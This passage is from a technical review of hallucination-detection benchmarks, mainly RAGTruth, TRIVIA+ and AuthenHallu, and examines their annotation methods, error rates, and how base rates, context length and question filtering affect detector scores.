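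RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ contain natural errors of this kind, and their labels mark whether the generated text is faithful to the supplied documents. RAGTruth covers three tasks with fairly short documents, while TRIVIA+ covers only question answering but includes some far longer documents.

### RAGTruth's tasks, models and labels

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected 17,790 responses by giving the same 2,965 inputs to six models:

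| Task | What the model received | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | An everyday question from MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, with three passages | 989 |
| Data-to-text writing | A structured Yelp record of a restaurant or nightlife business, with up to three customer reviews | 1,033 |
| News summarisation | An article from CNN/Daily Mail or a more recent news story | 943 |

The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mistral 7B, and the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2. For the first two tasks, the prompts included an instruction to use only the supplied material.

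Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked the exact spans of words that were wrong. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. If each flagged about as many responses as are flagged in the final labels, kappa for whole responses is about 0.8, which is high for hallucination labels.

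Each span belongs to one of four categories. A conflict contradicts the source or changes its meaning, while baseless information adds something the source does not contain.

| Category | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The business record says the restaurant does not take reservations. | The restaurant takes reservations. |
| Subtle conflict | A customer had trouble finding a table because the place is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
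| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968. | The couple divorced in 1968 but later reconciled. |
| Subtle baseless information | A review praises the "amazing happy hour". | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. |

The distinction between evident and subtle errors is not always clear. Niu and colleagues define subtle baseless information as inferred details, opinions or common assumptions, but nobody could infer those hours from the review. Their detectors found evident errors more easily than subtle ones, though the size of the difference depends on judgments like this one.

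*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels a passage as hallucinated if it contains at least one error span of any category. A passage that puts a crowd in the wrong place therefore gets the same label as one that invents a reconciliation.

### How often each model went wrong

The table shows the share of responses with at least one error, calculated from the published counts. The paper lists GPT-4's count for questions as 48, but the totals imply 42, so the table uses 42.

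| Model | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.6% | 26.3% | 5.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 4.2% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3% | 95.2% | 31.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.6% | 86.0% | 46.0% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 92.7% | 65.4% | 65.9% |
| All | 29.1% | 68.6% | 29.8% | 43.1% |

Data-to-text writing has by far the highest hallucination rate. Niu and colleagues attribute much of this to the models' inconsistent handling of times and business attributes in the structured records. Blank fields caused a particular problem. If a record leaves the WiFi field blank and the model writes that there is no WiFi, the annotators mark an error, because the record does not show whether there is WiFi. These errors make up 18% of the marked spans in this task, but 59% of GPT-4's. A more lenient rule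 for blank fields would therefore help GPT-4 more than any other model.

Longer responses contained more errors, and in answers and summaries the errors tended to come near the end. The length of the source mattered only for summaries, where the average number of errors rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest.

### A small trained model against prompted judges

Niu and colleagues held back 450 inputs, with their 2,700 responses, for testing and trained Llama 2 13B on the rest. They compared the trained model with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which were prompted to act as judges, and with two older detectors, SelfCheckGPT and LMvsLM. The table gives F1 on whole responses. The top row is calculated from the share of test responses that contain hallucinations. That share, inferred from the published results, is about 18% for questions, 64% for data-to-text,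 23% for summaries and 35% overall.

| Detector | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| LMvsLM, GPT-4-turbo | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

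The small trained model did best on every task. The prompted judges flagged far too much as hallucinated. GPT-4-turbo caught every hallucinated data-to-text response, but only by flagging nearly all the data-to-text responses, so its precision was 64%.

Some of the trained model's lead may come from recognising which model wrote a response. The same six models wrote the training and test responses, and their error rates differ widely. On the test set, a rule that flags every response from the four open models would have an F1 of about 0.62, almost the same as GPT-4-turbo's. A detector that learned to tell Mistral's style from GPT-4's would therefore gain a lot without checking any facts. Testing the trained model on responses from a seventh model would show how much this matters, but Niu and colleagues do not report such a test.

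*RAGognizer* (2026) reports that LettuceDetect, another detector trained on RAGTruth, has an AUROC of 0.92 on RAGTruth's questions but between 0.61 and 0.77 on three other question-answering benchmarks. Those benchmarks also differ in their definitions and documents, so the drop can't all be due to style.

Locating the hallucinated words in a response is much harder than detecting that the response contains a hallucination. Scored by character overlap with the annotators' spans, the trained model had an F1 of 0.53 and GPT-4-turbo had 0.28.

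Niu and colleagues also used their detector to choose between two responses to the same input, one from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral. Choosing at random gave a hallucinated response 52.4% of the time, and choosing the response with fewer detected errors lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no detected errors lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs without a response. Those inputs were probably harder, so some of this improvement comes from dropping them.

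### Does the original result still hold?

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reproduced the trained model's score with a training method that needs fewer computing resources. They trained Llama 2 on RAGTruth five times at each of two sizes, and one run at each size failed to produce usable output. The other four runs at each size averaged an F1 of 0.79 for the 13B model, the same as the original, and 0.75 for the 7B model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two sizes runs from −0.06 to 0.13, so these runs do not show that the larger model is better.

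Prompted judges have improved much more. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on RAGTruth's questions with a carefully written prompt, and its F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for a Mistral 7B trained on the benchmark. The real gap may be smaller, because they chose Mistral's threshold on the test data, while the judge had no threshold to tune. In *TPA* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.83 on the 450 test responses from Llama 2 7B. About 52% of those responses contain errors, so flagging them all would score 0.68. The original result therefore shows that training beat the judges available at the time, but gives little evidence about whether it beats current ones.

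RAGTruth's spans can also be used to test detectors on single claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues split 916 responses into claims, had the open model Qwen 2.5 32B check each one against the source, and compared the verdicts with the annotators' spans. The AUROC was 0.88, but at the threshold they used, only 40% of the claims Qwen flagged overlapped a marked span. Qwen was probably too strict, but the annotators also missed some errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a later re-annotation that marked hallucinations in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none.

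### TRIVIA+: longer documents from five sources

RAGTruth cannot test detectors on long documents. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's longest document has 2,632 tokens, while current models can take in hundreds of pages. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ partly to fill this gap. Its contexts, the reference material supplied with each question, average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, or roughly 15,000 words. But half of them are no longer than 2,800 characters.

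The questions and contexts come from five existing datasets. Of the 3,224 answers, 1,123 (35%) are hallucinated, but the rate varies widely by source:

| Source | Kind of question | Answers | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reasoning over a paragraph, often with arithmetic | 1,339 | 50.0% |
| MS MARCO | Web searches | 763 | 18.1% |
| Natural Questions | Searches answered from Wikipedia | 674 | 29.4% |
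| TriviaQA | Trivia | 309 | 31.7% |
| CovidQA | Medical questions about Covid-19 | 139 | 14.4% |

DROP supplies about 60% of the hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+, so a detector's overall score depends heavily on how well it detects counting and arithmetic errors, even though the benchmark covers several subjects.

The answers came from Google's Gemma 7B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model that Chen and colleagues cannot name for legal reasons. They say only that it came out in 2024 and has more than 150 billion parameters. The commercial model hallucinated in 18.4% of its answers, compared with 41.2% for Gemma and 42.6% for Mixtral. Mixtral wrote more than half of the answers, so the benchmark mostly tests detectors on answers from a 2023 model.

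### One sentence through the annotation

Annotators gave each sentence one of four labels:

- "Supported" means that the context backs the sentence, directly or by reasonable inference.
- "Contradicted" means that the sentence conflicts with the context.
- "Not mentioned" means that the context neither confirms nor refutes it.
- "Supplementary" is for remarks that do not bear on the question, such as a statement that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article.

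The first and last labels count as faithful and the other two as hallucinated. "Supplementary" does much the same job as ANAH's "no fact".

Chen and colleagues give the example of an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg. Its second sentence says that the battle took place near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and caused over 50,000 casualties. The context gives the place and says that the battle had the most casualties of the war, but it gives no number. The paper reports only the final label, so the votes below are invented to show the procedure:

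1. Two annotators read the sentence. One chooses "supported", having checked the place, and the other chooses "not mentioned" because of the number.
2. They disagree, so two more annotators vote. They split the same way, which leaves the vote at two against two.
3. A majority at this stage needs three of the four votes, so another two annotators vote. Both choose "not mentioned", which wins by four votes to two.
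4. The other two sentences in the answer are "supported". The strictest label decides the answer, with "contradicted" ranking above "not mentioned" and "not mentioned" above "supported". The whole answer therefore counts as hallucinated.

Only the first third of the data went through this procedure. Chen and colleagues then removed several weak annotators, identified using a statistical model that estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of votes. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each item in the other two thirds.

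The task was hard even for trained annotators. At the end of training, individuals were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If three annotators each had a 77% chance of choosing the correct one of two labels, and made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. The real figure may be higher, since the weakest annotators had left, or lower, since people often make the same mistake on a confusing text. Fleiss's kappa was 0.46 on items with three votes, well below the 0.77 for PHD and 0.81 for HaluEval's human-labelled responses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long contexts made the work harder.

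Under the strictest-label rule, one mislabeled correct sentence is enough to make a ten-sentence answer count as hallucinated. Chen and colleagues say they will release the sentence labels, so researchers can try other rules. They also supply four sets of deliberately noisy labels for training.

### Do detectors get worse on longer documents?

Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested had an F1 below 0.70 on TRIVIA+ but above 0.80 on HaluEval. All of them did worse when the context was longer than 5,000 characters.

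Hallucinations are also less common in that group, which alone lowers F1. The hallucination rate is 40.0% for contexts under 1,000 characters, 36.6% for those between 1,000 and 5,000, and 27.8% for longer ones. The last column below gives the estimated drop in each detector's F1 from the shortest group to the longest if only this rate changed. The estimate assumes that a detector catches the same share of hallucinated answers, and wrongly flags the same share of correct ones, at every length.

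| Detector | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 | Fall | Fall from base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on TRIVIA+ | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
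| LLM judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| LLM judge with optimised prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that all the detectors perform much worse on long contexts. But the base rate explains the plain LLM judge's entire drop in score, so these results are not evidence that it handles long documents worse than short ones. The scores of the trained Mistral and SelfCheckGPT dropped much more than the base rate can explain.

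Mistral was at a particular disadvantage because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of examples out of its training data. Unlike the judges, Mistral and SelfCheckGPT also use a single threshold chosen for the whole test set. If their scores tend to rise or fall as contexts get longer, that threshold will work poorly on long contexts even when the scores still rank answers well. Reporting AUROC for each length would separate the effect of the threshold from that of worse ranking.

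The long group is also small. Of the 645 test answers in TRIVIA+, about 200 should have contexts over 5,000 characters, with about 55 hallucinations among them. Context length also varies by source. DROP's paragraphs are short, so the long group probably contains few of its arithmetic questions, and comparing results by length partly compares different kinds of question.

*LongNovel* (2026) is a benchmark of novel summaries in Chinese and English. Its texts come in four lengths, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and exactly half of the test summaries at each length are hallucinated, so the base rate does not change with length. Its main measure, balanced accuracy, does not depend on the base rate either. Comparing a detector's results across the four lengths is therefore a fairer test of how length affects detection than comparing F1 scores on TRIVIA+. But many of LongNovel's errors are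 induced, and its shortest texts are longer than most of those in TRIVIA+.

Long contexts can also stop a detector from working. ReDeEP, which Chen and colleagues ran on Llama 2, uses the model's internal activity to estimate how much the model draws on the supplied text and how much on its own knowledge. On a 95-gigabyte graphics card, ReDeEP ran out of memory for between 14% and 22% of TRIVIA+ test answers, depending on the size of the model, and those answers received a neutral score of 0.5. With the 7B model, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.74 on RAGTruth and 0.59 on TRIVIA+.

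Whether TRIVIA+ is harder than RAGTruth in general depends on the detector and the measure:

| Detector | F1, RAGTruth questions | F1, TRIVIA+ | AUROC, RAGTruth questions | AUROC, TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on each benchmark | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as LLM judge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

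The judge has a higher F1 on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth because hallucinations are about twice as common in TRIVIA+, but its AUROC is lower, which means it separates good answers from bad ones less well. SelfCheckGPT does much better on TRIVIA+ by both measures.

### True statements that count as errors

Both benchmarks count a true statement as a hallucination if the supplied text does not support it. The Gettysburg answer is an example, since a common estimate of the casualties is about 51,000. In another example, from TRIVIA+'s guidelines for annotators, an answer about *Toy Story 5* correctly calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article does not give his job, so the label is "not mentioned". Annotators must also accept a false statement if the article supports it.

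Niu and colleagues defend this rule by noting that models often get detailed facts wrong from memory, partly because what they learned may be out of date, and that models in RAG systems are usually instructed not to add facts without a source. This argument is convincing for a system whose users expect to trace every claim to a document, but less so when a benchmark score is used as evidence that a detector catches falsehoods. A detector that looks up Docter's job and correctly accepts the sentence would be marked wrong.

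RAGTruth lets researchers measure the effect because its annotators added a mark to unsupported spans that may be true. These make up 13.5% of all the spans, with shares of 29% in question answering, 10% in data-to-text writing and 8% in summaries. Researchers interested in factuality can leave them out and score the detectors again. TRIVIA+ has no such mark, so someone would first have to check its "not mentioned" sentences against outside sources.

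### One task and a filtered set of questions

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRIVIA+ leaves out summarisation, translation and conversation. In RAGTruth, GPT-3.5 made errors in 8% of its answers to questions but in 26% of its descriptions of businesses. The trained Llama detector had an F1 of 0.88 on data-to-text writing but only 0.59 on summaries. Because the task can matter this much, a detector's score on TRIVIA+ is weak evidence of how it would handle summaries, even long ones.

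How Chen and colleagues chose the questions may also have affected which errors the benchmark contains. They had the commercial model answer questions from the five datasets and compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer using ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. They kept the questions whose answers scored below 0.1, because they expected more hallucinations there. Gemma and Mixtral answered the same questions.

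Low overlap with the reference answer was a weak sign of error. The questions were chosen using the commercial model's answers, yet fewer than one in five of those answers contained a hallucination. Reference answers in these datasets are often only a few words long, so a correct answer written in full sentences can have a very low overlap score.

The filter also removes some errors, which is more worrying. If the reference answer is "July 1–3, 1863" and a model answers "July 1–4, 1863", the answer is wrong but shares most of its words with the reference, so the filter would discard the question. Readers easily miss small errors like this, and a detector that also misses them would score no lower on TRIVIA+.

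Chen and colleagues recognise that the filter may leave out such errors. Their reply is that detectors perform about equally well at different levels of overlap, so the filter does not seem to favour errors that are easy to detect. They compared answers with a ROUGE score below 0.01 with those between 0.01 and 0.1:

| Detector | AUROC, below 0.01 | AUROC, 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on TRIVIA+ | 0.775 | 0.723 |
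| SelfCheckGPT, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.791 | 0.772 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The differences are small, but both groups are below the cut-off of 0.1, so the comparison includes none of the high-overlap answers that the objection is about. Two of the three detectors also did slightly better on the answers with the least overlap, as expected if low-overlap errors are easier to find. Labelling a few hundred answers to questions that the filter rejected would test the objection much more directly.

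## Responses from real user conversations (AuthenHallu)

Ren and colleagues built AuthenHallu from 400 conversations that people had already had with chatbots, and annotators labelled each of the 800 responses. The questions in TRIVIA+ came from existing datasets, and researchers wrote or collected the prompts for the other benchmarks described so far.

### The argument for real user questions

Ren and colleagues object to induced errors because people don't ordinarily ask chatbots to hallucinate. They also object to benchmarks that collect natural errors with questions supplied by researchers, because those questions may not resemble what users ask. PHD is the clearest example, since all 300 of its passages answer the same request for a brief Wikipedia entry. If the wording and subject of a question affect which mistakes a model makes, a detector that does well on such passages may do worse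 with real users.

This is plausible, but Ren and colleagues do not test it. Testing it would mean putting researchers' questions to the same chatbots and checking whether the resulting errors are easier to detect. The objection is weaker for some benchmarks, such as RAGTruth, whose questions began as real web searches, although nobody had put them to a chatbot.

### From a million conversations to 400

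The conversations come from a public log that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. They collected it between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Ren and colleagues reduced the million conversations to 400 as follows:

1. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two responses, and with questions of 3 to 156 words. They dropped duplicates, incomplete conversations, anything that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged, and the 26% of conversations with redactions, such as blanked-out names. About 48,000 remained.
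2. They converted the questions to embeddings and grouped the opening questions into 45 clusters and the follow-up questions into 20. GPT-4o named each cluster from its 25 most distinctive words. Ren and colleagues then removed the clusters about writing stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively. This left about 25,600 conversations on 24 topics.
3. They sampled each topic in proportion to its size, taking the conversations nearest the centre of the cluster. A cluster of 2,062 conversations, for example, supplied 32.

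### What counts as a hallucination

The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with fact | 157 | The model denies that an object falling from 100 metres lands with the same energy that it gains by being lifted 100 metres. |
| Conflict with the input | 85 | A user asks how to make amphetamine, and the model describes the drug instead. |
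| Conflict with context | 9 | The model makes inconsistent steps while working out the price of a bat and arrives at minus 50 cents. |

Like FELM and the human-labelled part of HaluEval, AuthenHallu counts irrelevant responses as errors. The annotators marked the amphetamine response because it does not answer the question, though some readers would call it a sensible refusal. Excluding conflicts with the input would lower the hallucination rate to 20.8%.

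The bat example is an arithmetic error, and its answer of a negative price is also false, so the annotators could reasonably have chosen "conflict with fact". There are only nine conflicts with context, so labeling a few examples differently would noticeably change the size of that category.

Hallucination rates vary widely by topic. They are highest for mathematics and number problems and for dates and calendar information, both at 60%. The rate is 36% for medical and health information and 17% for business writing, while six topics, including jokes, have no hallucinations. However, the average topic has only 17 conversations, or about 33 responses. If the mathematics topic is of average size, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 43% to 77%.

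The three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, with a kappa of 0.591. Ren and colleagues do not say how they settled disagreements. One of the annotators then labelled the other 200 alone, so agreement cannot be measured for those.

### Six judges without search

Ren and colleagues tested six open models as LLM judges. Each judge received one question and its response, along with a short definition of hallucination, and had to reply with only a label. The judges could not search the web. The table gives percentages. The first row and the last column are calculated from the published results.

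| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with previous turn | Correct responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 31.4 | 100 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 45.8 | 50.8 | 48.5 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 48.1 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.9 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 28 |
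| Qwen 3 32B | 63.3 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 17 |

Qwen 3 had the highest F1, 16 points above the score for flagging every response. Three of the other judges beat that baseline by only three or four points, and Mistral 7B fell below it. Mistral's flags were still better than random, since 62% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated, twice the base rate. Its F1 is low because it flagged only about one response in seven.

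Majority voting among the judges did not help. The best combination (Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1) had an F1 of 62.7. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models tend to make the same mistakes, so voting often fails to correct the stronger models' errors.

In another test, the judges saw the first question and response before judging the second. This lowered the F1 of five of the six judges, even though it should help with follow-up questions that make little sense alone. Qwen 3 improved slightly because it wrongly flagged 24 fewer responses, though it missed 10 more hallucinations. Llama 3.1's false alarms rose from 103 to 236, all of the increase coming from second responses, since its verdicts on first responses did not change. It may have been reacting to something in the first exchange instead of judging the second.

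The judges were also poor at naming the category of a known hallucination. Always answering "conflict with fact" would give an average F1 of 48, weighted by category size. Gemma 3 scored 70, but Qwen 3, the best detector, scored 41 and Qwen 2.5 only 17.

### How much better could a detector do?

Ren and colleagues conclude that models used this way are not yet reliable enough for real-world detection. That is a fair description of these six judges, but the labels also limit how high any detector can score. If the kappa of 0.591 applies to the yes-or-no labels, and each annotator flagged about 31.4% of responses, two annotators would agree on about 82% of them. Treating one annotator as a detector and the other's labels as correct then gives:

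$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{2p} = 1 - \frac{0.176}{2 \times 0.314} \approx 0.72$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p$ is the share of responses that each annotator flags. A trained annotator would therefore probably score about 0.72, only about 0.08 above Qwen 3's 0.64. Even a much better judge might not score far above 0.72, particularly on the half of the data that only one person labelled.

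Nobody appears to have published a score on AuthenHallu for a stronger judge or for one with web search. Either would probably help with detecting conflicts with fact, and letting a judge reason before answering would probably help with arithmetic, as it did for GPT-4 on FELM's word problems. The nearest figure is from a very different task. Monperrus (2026) reports an F1 of 0.93 for frontier models at identifying known hallucinations about the biography of one person, Monperrus himself. User conversations cover far more subjects, and what counts as an error is often less clear.

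### How realistic are the conversations?

These real users were not typical. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most visitors to their website were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the same conversations as "evaluation sessions". Signs of this remain in AuthenHallu. Five of its 24 topics have AI or chatbots in their names, and the question about the bat is a well-known puzzle with the numbers changed. People who ask a chatbot such a puzzle usually want to see whether it gets the answer right. Although these questions are authentic in Ren and colleagues' sense, they are fairly similar to the ones researchers write.

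Of the 400 conversations, 46% used Vicuna 13B, the website's default model. Only 28 used commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including five with GPT-4. The hallucination rate of 31.4% therefore mainly reflects small open models from 2023.

The filtering removed much of what people use chatbots for. Zheng and colleagues found that most questions in the log were about coding and software, yet AuthenHallu leaves out programming. Removing stories and code cut the pool of conversations almost in half. The 156-word limit also excludes most requests that include a long document, such as a report to summarise.

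Choosing conversations near the centre of each cluster keeps the mix of topics but favours the most typical opening questions within each topic. If models make different mistakes on unusual questions, AuthenHallu will contain few of those mistakes. Drawing at random from each cluster would have avoided this without any extra labelling.

Even a perfect sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M would represent only one group of users. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to identify which log a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. The classifier distinguished LMSYS-Chat-1M from WildChat, a log of people using free GPT-based chatbots, with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 74.9% after Suh and Chang matched the two sets by topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length. A detector's score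 on AuthenHallu might therefore not hold for users of another chatbot, even if they asked about the same subjects.

Newer logs would at least avoid the reliance on old models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini account for 90% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). Ren and colleagues' selection procedure would work on that log with few changes, so updating the benchmark would mainly take annotators' time.

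### HaluEval-Wild and WildHallucinations

Two earlier benchmarks also draw on real users, but they measure how often models hallucinate rather than test detectors. For *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through the website ShareGPT. They trained a classifier to find difficult questions, using questions whose replies contained phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" as examples. They then selected questions on which Alpaca, a weak early model, hallucinated, until they had 100 of each of five types. The types include requests for images or sound and questions that contain mistakes.

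The selected questions are nearly the opposite of those in AuthenHallu, which favours typical ones. When ChatGPT apologises, it has often declined a request, so the selection probably favours requests that a chatbot should refuse or cannot fulfil. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may not represent everyday use.

GPT-4 scores a model by comparing the model's responses with reference answers that GPT-4 wrote with the help of web search. GPT-4-Turbo hallucinated on 18.6% of the questions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 35.5%. Experts checked 20 of the reference answers and found a hallucination in one.

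*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) took only the subjects of users' questions from WildChat, about 7,900 names of people, places, products and other things, and asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each. Software split the paragraphs into claims and checked them against web pages. Because the wording of the request never changes, the test is closer to PHD than to a conversation, but its subjects are more varied. Of these subjects, 52% have no Wikipedia page, and models made more errors on those.

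Zhao and colleagues also found that people were among the hardest subjects. The web pages supported only 80% of GPT-3.5's claims about people, compared with 92% of its claims about places. AuthenHallu probably contains few questions about named individuals, because Ren and colleagues dropped every conversation with a blanked-out name. A detector's score on AuthenHallu is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch false claims about people, the main subject of WikiBio GPT-3.

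## Whether results on induced errors carry over to natural ones

Ren and colleagues avoided induced errors because chatbot users don't ask for hallucinations. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that induced errors are easier to detect even when they look natural to a human reader, and they call benchmarks built from them "deceptive". If they are right, scores on HaluEval overstate how well detectors find natural errors. Inflated scores could still rank detectors correctly, and induced errors could still be good training data, so each use needs its own evidence.

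### The same detectors on HaluEval, RAGTruth and TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues' main evidence is that F1 scores are much lower on natural errors than on induced ones. On HaluEval's questions, their trained Mistral 7B scored 0.996 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted as a judge, scored 0.825. Both scored below 0.7 on RAGTruth's questions and on TRIVIA+.

But about 50% of the test items are hallucinated in HaluEval, 18% in RAGTruth and 35% in TRIVIA+, and F1 falls with the base rate. To correct for this, take a detector's recall $r$ and its false alarm rate $f$ on HaluEval, and calculate the F1 it would have at another base rate $p$:

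$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{pr + p + (1-p)f}$$

The judge caught 87% of HaluEval's wrong answers and flagged 24% of the correct ones. If those rates held at RAGTruth's base rate, its F1 would be 0.59. The table gives the same calculation for the other detectors.

| Detector | HaluEval | HaluEval at 18% | RAGTruth | HaluEval at 35% | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
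| Mistral 7B, trained on each benchmark | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as LLM judge | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

After this correction, the judge does slightly better on RAGTruth than on HaluEval and only a little worse on TRIVIA+. Its AUROC follows the same pattern, at 0.815 on HaluEval, 0.825 on RAGTruth and 0.766 on TRIVIA+. The trained Mistral's AUROC falls from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. So HaluEval is far easier for a detector trained on it, but there is little sign that it is easier for other detectors.

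The likely reason is that a trained detector can learn the style of the requested errors. Chen and colleagues also plotted the answers by their embeddings. HaluEval's wrong answers stood apart from the right ones, while hallucinated and correct answers in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed together. The projection used labels from the training items, so the plot mostly confirms that HaluEval's right and wrong answers differ in a way a trained detector can learn.

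With Claude, SelfCheckGPT has an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluEval, where the errors are induced, and 0.80 on TRIVIA+ and 0.59 on RAGTruth, where they are natural. The gap between the two natural benchmarks is larger than the gap between HaluEval and TRIVIA+, so something other than whether the errors are induced or natural must matter a great deal.

Several differences between the benchmarks could contribute to Mistral's drop. HaluEval's answers are often only a few words long, so a detector has only one thing to check, and its supporting texts average 344 characters, compared with about 1,300 in RAGTruth and 9,300 in TRIVIA+. Labelling mistakes also limit scores on the natural benchmarks. If 13% of TRIVIA+'s labels were wrong, half of them hallucinations labelled as correct and half the reverse, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.81. Mistral's drop is too large for label noise alone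 to explain, but it isn't purely a measure of how much harder natural errors are to detect.

### PARALLAX and the answer in the prompt

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) make a much broader criticism in *PARALLAX*, concluding that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They ran 22 detectors, most of which read a model's internal states, on six datasets using Llama 3.3 70B. They also ran four of the detectors on eleven other models, using two of the datasets.

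Two results support this. A score based only on text similarity, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe for measuring how internal states change between layers, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval when the model wrote new answers to the questions.

The shortcut behind the first result is in their own test format. They put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt and describe HaluEval as built this way. But HaluEval's original test shows a model only one answer at a time, and so does the judge prompt of Chen and colleagues. The text-similarity score also needs both answers:

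$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer, and tfidf turns a text into word counts weighted toward rare words. As printed, the formula doesn't depend on which answer the detector is judging, so the right and wrong answers to a question get the same score. No detector in the original test had access to the information that produced the 0.98, whatever that information was.

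HaluEval has its own shortcut, because a classifier can recognize the requested errors by their style. Chundru and Biswas's classifier kept a high F1 without the supporting text, which is much stronger evidence of a flaw in the dataset than the text-similarity score.

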